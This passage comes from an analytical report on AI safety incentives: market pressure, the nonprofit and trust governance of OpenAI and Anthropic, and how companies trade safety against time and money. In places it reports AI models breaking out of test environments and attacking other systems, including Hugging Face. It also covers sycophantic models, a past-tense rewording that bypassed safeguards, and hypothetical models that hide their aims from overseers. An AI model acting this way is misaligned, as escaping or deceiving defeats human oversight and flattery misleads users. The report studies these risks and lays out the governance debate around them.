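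The provider tends to do too little training, since it bears the full cost and receives only the share φ of the benefit. With a flat fee and φ = ρ = 0.5, it does a quarter of the optimal amount if the agencies still do some training of their own. The agencies then make up the shortfall at greater expense, so they lose money rather than safety. If they leave the training entirely to the provider, the finished product can be less safe than they would collectively have been willing to pay for.

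Tsoy also considers rival providers, and finds that they would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety training. But in this model, unlike in the race models, developers gain nothing by releasing a product sooner. Tsoy also assumes that AI never gives one client enough of an advantage to drive out the others, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The results apply to frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer as developers collect more training data. Nobody has shown that the chance of losing control of a model falls in the same way.

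### Who pays for the research

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Few universities or charities can pay that much. If safety researchers need leading models to work on, someone has to fund those models through sales or government money.

Amodei thinks safety researchers need powerful models. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he calls the nature of the dangers "an empirical question" that requires building and studying powerful systems. TIME notes elsewhere that the argument may be true but is "also good for business". Recent events lend the argument some support. Researchers with only weak models could not have studied the July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment, and Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research needed AI agents good enough to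 do research.

This is a better argument for access to frontier models than for competing to build them. A company could give outside researchers the same access, although it would have commercial reasons not to. Revenue also brings obligations. According to Kahn, Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in. Investors were covering the shortfall, and they expect a return. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder.

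The larger difficulty is that the same revenue pays for capability research. A company that doubles both budgets funds twice as much safety research but has less time to finish it. Commercial success lowers the risk only if safety research advances faster than capabilities, and higher revenue doesn't guarantee that.

### Faults that only users find

When a company releases a model, millions of users test it for free and run into many problems that laboratory tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests barely changed. In other work, researchers got past safeguards just by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. Any test team would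 struggle to anticipate all such problems.

A company also learns who is misusing its models when the public can use them. Kahn reports that Anthropic's investigators caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get jobs at American companies. A secret project with a few hundred trusted users would have had little chance of learning about either kind of misuse, and could keep quiet about any fault it did find.

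The drawback is that the public bears the harm while the company learns. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects companies to release models even when they know internally that "outsized harms are probable". Another comment in the survey points the other way: developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. (These are individual opinions, not findings.)

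Users also report only the faults that bother them. Chatbots tend to flatter, and people like it. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model as more capable and more moral, even though the flattery worsened their judgement. A company that trains its models on users' approval will then get more flattery without losing sales. *Position* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, so public exposure can correct even a fault that many users enjoy. But ordinary demand would not have been enough without people who recognised flattery as a fault.

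Amodei argues that selling to businesses avoids much of this problem, because companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive. That seems right for flattery, since a bank gains little from a chatbot that agrees with everyone. Selling to businesses helps less with a model that hides its aims, because such a model could satisfy a bank for years.

### The race to the top

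If customers and regulators reward the most careful company, its rivals might have to match its precautions, and competition would then raise standards instead of lowering them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and cites it as one reason for publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic would put in place before training or releasing models with those capabilities.

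Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies also introduced classifiers (AI models that screen requests and answers) to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks in writing rules for frontier companies.

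It is less clear that competition was responsible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to work that METR, a nonprofit, did in 2023. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* adds that shared pressure from regulators could explain why the frameworks look alike. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, two months after Anthropic published its policy, and we can't observe what would have happened without one or the other.

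Companies can also copy a document more easily than a practice. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, outside reviewers graded nine companies. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− to F. For existential safety, which covers preparations for the most severe failures, no company scored above D+ and six received an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied largely on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the three failing companies and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so their low grades partly reflect the lack of a response. Still, after nearly three years with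 an example to follow, the companies had not converged much.

Cost may explain why. Anthropic found its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse affordable, but says that stronger safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. Under the new policy, it promises to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the costs are comparable. Williams and Freund welcome that promise, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If so, rivals would copy weaker commitments as readily as they copied stronger ones, much like the players in the race experiment. A race to the top seems most plausible for safeguards that are cheap and visible to outsiders.

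### People who never bought anything

The victims of a biological attack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker, in which case they can't punish its developer by cancelling a subscription. Tsoy's model leaves out people outside the market, and its main measure of welfare excludes even the harm that accidents do to consumers.

Reputation restores some of this missing pressure. Kahn reports that business customers like how hard it is to make Claude explain how to build a bioweapon, and no bank wants its chatbot to do so. But the pressure depends on the right company getting the bad publicity. If an attacker used several models, or nobody learned which model the attacker used, the provider could keep its customers.

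### Losses larger than a company can pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the courts make it pay for all the harm it causes until its money runs out. It is considering a precaution that would lower the chance of a particular accident by one percentage point.

| Harm from the accident | Value of the precaution to everyone | Value to the company | Company's share |
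|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $2 billion | 10% |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | 1% |

For accidents that cost up to $200 billion, the company's incentives are perfect. Beyond that point, the company will pay no more than $2 billion to make an accident less likely, even if the accident is ten or a hundred times worse. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the company will turn it down in the last two rows, although the benefit to the world would be 4 and 40 times the price.

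The limit also affects which dangers the company addresses. Suppose it can afford to fix only one of two faults. The first has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the second has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion. Fixing the first saves the company $5 billion in expected losses. Fixing the second saves the world $200 billion but, because of the limit, saves the company only $2 billion. A company that maximizes profit therefore fixes the first. Its safety record would look excellent, because it prevents the accidents that would otherwise happen often enough for people to notice.

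The real limit can be lower than a company's market value, because much of that value reflects expected future profits. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in late 2025, but Kahn reports that losing a single copyright case, which it settled for $1.5 billion, might have bankrupted it.

Growth raises the limit, however. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic has since hoped for, the company in the table would pay up to $14 billion for the same precaution. A rich company has more to lose than a struggling one, and to that extent profit makes it more careful, quite apart from any law that requires it to insure against losses it could not pay. (The table ignores the danger to the owners' own lives.)

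### Models that no customer uses

In an intelligence explosion, the most valuable use of a new model might be building the next one. A company could then keep its best model in-house for months, or never sell it. Clients would not pay extra for that model's safety, the public would not find its faults, and rivals could not copy precautions they had not seen.

The company would become its own customer, so a research assistant that fakes results or breaks the training code would waste the company's time and chips. The company would also receive the whole benefit of making its assistant more reliable, whereas Tsoy's provider has to share that benefit with clients. It would therefore have a strong incentive to fix faults that slow research down. Its incentive would be weaker for faults that don't, such as a model doing excellent work while secretly shaping its successor for its own ends.

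For now, the internal and public models are closely related. Anthropic sells its programming tool, Claude Code, and Claude also uses it to draft most of the company's own code, so paying customers test much of what its researchers rely on. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, told Kahn that the company built the tool partly because it could speed up progress towards superhuman AI. Customer testing offers less protection as the gap between internal and public models grows. The OpenAI models that broke out in July 2026 were unreleased, so no customer could have given a warning.

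Companies might also come to need customers less. In one version of Gan's race, companies leave no computing power for serving customers. Real companies need revenue to pay for chips, but investors who expect a very large prize might cover that cost for a while.

Something else would then have to replace customer scrutiny. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that can cover internal models, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic has to include an internal model only if it judges that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, so in most cases the company judges the risks of its own models.

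## Do nonprofit control and public-benefit charters hold once large sums are at stake?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent investors from dictating how they build powerful AI. OpenAI put its business under a nonprofit, and Anthropic lets an independent trust elect most of its board. Both companies' directors should therefore be able to turn down money when earning it would be dangerous. Investors' latest valuations of the two companies total well over $2 trillion, so the sums the directors might have to turn down are now very large.

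### What a legal form can and cannot do

An organization's legal form determines who appoints its directors, whose interests they must serve and who can sue them. Shareholders elect the board of an ordinary company and can sue directors who betray shareholders' interests. A nonprofit's directors usually choose their own successors, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they neglect the charitable purpose.

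Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. If a public benefit corporation there puts profit ahead of its public purpose, only shareholders can sue the directors over that balance, and people endangered by the company cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Courts defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but the law will rarely force them to.

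No legal form can make investors put in more money or stop employees from resigning. A charity that runs a museum still has its paintings if funding stops or staff leave, but much of an AI company's value lies in employees who can leave and in future computing power that someone has to pay for.

After Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. DeepMind could not insist, because Google owned the shares and paid for the research. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team.

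### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's founders had the advantage of choosing its structure before they took large sums from anyone. They made it a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Its leaders were worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

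A promise to step aside for a rival could make a race much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be more careful if its closest rival will step aside. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI's charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and to work out the details case by case.

The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which was expensive. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The cap would have made little difference if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful software company, but it limited what investors could gain if OpenAI won the race and earned enormous profits. It therefore reduced the prize that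 makes speed so attractive in the race models.

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. By 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit still controlled the company and had reserved the right to govern any AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board did not need anyone's permission to dismiss him. Microsoft had no vote, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

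Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

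Those directors kept their legal power throughout the week, and no court overruled them. They lost because using that power would have left them running a company with almost no staff, while the same people continued the same research at Microsoft without a nonprofit in control. A board's legal power over its company isn't enough to stop the work if the staff can do it elsewhere.

The episode is weaker evidence that financial interests override safety concerns. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision badly, so employees may have signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board was wrong. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might keep more of its staff.

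### What each side kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health and education. Investors were pressing OpenAI to convert. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reserved the right to withhold much of a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025.

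The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop the plan. After nearly a year of talks with them, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions and completed a different conversion on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new corporation that day, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

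OpenAI's restructure removed the profit caps, and every shareholder now gains in proportion to the company's value. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it was giving up its claim to the trillions that AGI might earn. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI.

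It kept more power than OpenAI had first proposed:

- The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
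- The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects these duties.

Other shareholders can also dismiss directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation still holds 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote against it to reach two-thirds.

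Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and outside advocates who had opposed the original plan, thinks the result is substantially better but still doubts that the Foundation will use its powers. At the time of the conversion, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave that board within a year. If most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors would give it little control over the company. The committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

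The Foundation's wealth creates a further conflict, because directors who halted a release to protect the mission could shrink the Foundation's charitable budget. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that OpenAI is valued at $852 billion. If halting a release cut that value by a tenth, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $22 billion. That is nearly as much as the $25 billion the Foundation has promised for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025).

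The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which implies a company worth around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The award depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so it rewards being very large in 2040 more than arriving early. But in a race where the winner takes most of the market, the company that arrives early may also be the one that is very large in 2040.

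### What remains of the charter

The attorneys general also made the new corporation adopt the 2018 charter, including the promise to stop and assist. But OpenAI did not write that promise into the certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would be legally binding only if it were included there.

OpenAI's leaders now describe their aims differently. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles, and Euronews (2026) found nothing in it about stepping aside for another project. Seven months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition "drives progress" and "helps prevent a concentration of power", whereas the 2018 charter had mentioned competition mainly as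 a danger. Both views can be right, but a company that considers competition healthy will find it harder to decide that it is time to stop competing.

The mission statement has also become shorter. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions in the nonprofit's yearly tax filings and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. The wording matters because the Foundation's directors have to judge safety decisions by the mission alone, although a change of wording proves little on its own.

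### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and now owns a competitor, tried to get a court to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the nonprofit into a money-making business without his knowledge. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled (Ruwitch, 2026).

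The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused donations or broken promises. OpenAI therefore won without any ruling that the conversion was proper, and the attorneys general remain best placed to enforce the conversion's terms.

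### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, gave a single special share, called Class T, to a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of setting up a nonprofit parent. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The share earns nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Their job is to prepare for extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers have reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of putting market leadership above everything else. Anthropic does not expect them to interfere in everyday business.

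loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes how the board worked shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. For several months, then, the Trust's majority existed only on paper, because the trustees had not filled a seat that they alone could fill.

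The Trust is not permanent either. In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. The full trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how large that majority had to be. Under the company's certificate, as loops reads it, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent.

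The share offering added another layer of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a single Class F share that the seven co-founders own jointly. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees receive shares that vote only on a few matters, and business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. According to the prospectus, members of the public "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

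*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. Until then, the founders can keep control even if they give away 98% of their stock. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

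Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trustees would gain real control only after most of the founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

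| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses a majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Weigh the mission against profit |
| Who can get round the safeguard | Two-thirds of shareholders, slowly | Founders and employees together |
| Who can sue over the mission | Attorneys general and large shareholders | Shareholders |

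OpenAI's formal rules are now stricter than Anthropic's, although Anthropic has the better reputation for caution. Anthropic depends more on its seven founders keeping their original goals. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that Anthropic's structure may protect long-term research from impatient investors but concentrates authority in a small group.

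### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, and the first trades the next day briefly took it above $2 trillion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second.

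In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have ever given when selling shares. Mowshowitz objects that the passages on existential risk are brief and that the prospectus treats AI alignment mostly as a routine technical matter. In his reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to give up money for safety, and would slow down only if the whole industry did.

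Elsewhere in the prospectus, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as its core business plan and tells investors that rivals will beat it if it does not succeed. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are presumably spread over many years, and Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the offering, but it can meet commitments of that size only by growing very fast. So Anthropic has promised its shareholders the process that its public purpose gives it most reason to be careful about.

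The share price is a rough measure of what investors expect from the public-benefit structure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that had to consider humanity's long-term benefit as well as their own. Yet Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened 34% above the sale price. Nobody can observe what shares in an ordinary company with the same business would have sold for. But investors who bought at that price can't have expected the directors to give up much profit, unless they thought caution would make up the loss.

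### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had seemed likely to go public at about the same time. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush, and Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) report in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that he gave AI safety as the reason. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) notes that fears about the pace of development were growing.

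Delaying a public listing could help, because a listed company's share price would fall within minutes if it paused its research, and employees with shares would notice. However, OpenAI already has impatient investors, and staying private also lets a company disclose less. The public learned about Anthropic's computing commitments and voting rules because the law requires a prospectus. Going public also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. Anyone with $2 million of Anthropic's shares meets the threshold for suing, whereas a shareholder in OpenAI needs 2% of the company, which is worth about $17 billion.

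### Broken, or not yet tested?

One reading of this history is that the charters failed. OpenAI gave up the profit caps, the nonprofit's right to govern AGI and any legally binding promise to stop competing. These constraints would have mattered most if OpenAI came close to building AGI first, but they were obstacles for investors who wanted an ordinary share of the profits. The 2023 crisis had already shown that a board can do little when its staff have an offer from another employer.

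The other reading is that some nonprofit control survived. The original plan of December 2024, backed by financial interests worth hundreds of billions of dollars, would have ended that control, but the Foundation still appoints the board and can still halt a release. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. They owned no shares, and OpenAI could not escape them by threatening to leave for Microsoft. This suggests that safeguards last longer when someone outside the company can enforce them. Anthropic has no comparable enforcer, and its structure has not yet been tested by a serious disagreement between the trustees and the founders.

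Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has publicly blocked a valuable model that managers wanted to release. If one of them tried, staff might find it harder to leave than in 2023. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, and few rivals could hire them all and supply the chips they need. But employees would also have much more money at stake, and the company would still have to pay for its computing power while the release was blocked.

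During an intelligence explosion, the dangerous decision might concern a model the company never releases. OpenAI's committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the power the attorneys general spelled out is to halt "the release of models or AI systems". Whether the committee could also stop a training run, or forbid OpenAI's own researchers to use a model, may depend on the document OpenAI has not published.

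## What have AI companies done when safety cost them time or money?

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly overruled the managers, so the managers' decisions are the best evidence of how the two companies weigh safety against time and money. OpenAI failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them, but it put its largest planned training run on hold after a security failure. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet it has kept finished models off the market.

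The bad cases have four plausible explanations, which predict slightly different behaviour. If the cause is money, a company should cut corners whenever sales are at stake, even when it has no close rival. If the cause is rivalry, it should be most careless when a competitor is close. If the cause is haste, people should skip even inexpensive precautions to meet a deadline. If the company honestly misjudged a danger, it should change course soon after learning about it, even at its own expense.

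### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using its 20%.

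OpenAI hadn't specified whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, so in theory the company could have caught up later. Catching up would also have become easier as its computing capacity grew. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has put that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, running continuously, keeping it would have taken about 7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

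The early refusals may have been an honest miscalculation, since ChatGPT's popularity had surprised OpenAI and left it short of chips. But a temporary shortage doesn't explain why the company closed the team instead of waiting for the next delivery. Leike's explanation, that products came first, fits better. (Some of the researchers moved to other teams, so OpenAI's total spending on alignment may have fallen less than the closure suggests. A yearly figure for the computing power it spends on alignment would show whether it did.)

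### Less time for testing

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, staff and outside groups had only days to test some new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests and balanced speed and thoroughness well.

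Automation could explain part of the change, but it can't explain how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's main safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that rivalry with Google influenced the date, although OpenAI might have chosen it for ordinary marketing reasons.

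A year later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and soon had to withdraw it. By the company's own account, some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked fine and the users who tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give such warnings more weight. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI misjudged the update, but it did so by trusting users' approval, the measure closest to sales, over its testers' concerns.

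### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some safeguards can now depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar measures.

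Such clauses are defensible, because locking up a model protects few people if a rival's equally capable model will already help anyone build a weapon. But they let the least careful company influence everyone else's safeguards, and they let the company that wants to relax its rules judge whether the conditions have been met. The situation resembles Tan's model, in which each player ignores the catastrophe because it expects the other to go ahead anyway.

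In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by certain employees with access to the relevant systems. It then applied that standard, along with filters against biological and chemical misuse, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need either. An early version of the filters had made a model about 24% more expensive to run.

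When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued. According to TIME, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Rivalry best explains this case, because Anthropic gives it as the reason. The requirement of a lead also makes some strategic sense, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a clear lead allows a team to be careful. However, under this policy a company level with its rivals would never have to stop, even though a close race is more dangerous.

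It is harder to say how often companies keep their promises overall. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023, checking 30 indicators against what the companies had disclosed. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

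Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that had excellent security but told nobody about it would also have scored zero. Their method therefore measures openness as much as good conduct. It covers only the promises made to the White House, so OpenAI's broken promise to its alignment team did not affect the company's score.

### The warnings before the breakout

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response, according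 to a longer version of the report, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, includes OpenAI's defence. A spokesman said the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its research, but recognises that it has to improve faster. 杨 adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their own models left a test environment and attacked other systems without the company noticing.

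Several companies made the same mistake, so some of it was probably honest misjudgement. But OpenAI's executives had received a specific warning and reportedly cited the release date as their reason for going ahead, so haste is the best explanation. It is less clear why the date mattered so much. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff were raising concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. At that time OpenAI had far less revenue to protect and no sizeable rival chatbot to beat. The lapses therefore seem to come partly from habits that OpenAI formed as a young company and never stopped to fix.

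The full emails might show whether rivalry or money was the cause. Rivalry would be more likely if the executives had discussed a competitor's launch, and money if they had discussed missed sales. It would also help to know what the two employees had asked for and what it would have cost.

### What the pause cost OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, gives a rough estimate of the cost of better monitoring and explains why the company was slowing down. Its models had compromised Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training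 run over cyber risks* reports that when work resumed, the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, by the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026), gives the fullest account of the costs. The new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, or roughly one extra chip for every five running a monitored model. If the employees had asked for something similar before the breakout, OpenAI's executives turned down a large but affordable expense.

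OpenAI paused at a difficult time financially. 刘 reports that its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. The timing of the pause suggests that short-term financial interests don't always prevail.

Some sceptical commenters whom 刘 quotes thought the pause was marketing, or that a laboratory could use safety as an excuse for a training run going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Evidence that the run had been on schedule would count against the second suspicion, and so would a later delay that made OpenAI lose customers.

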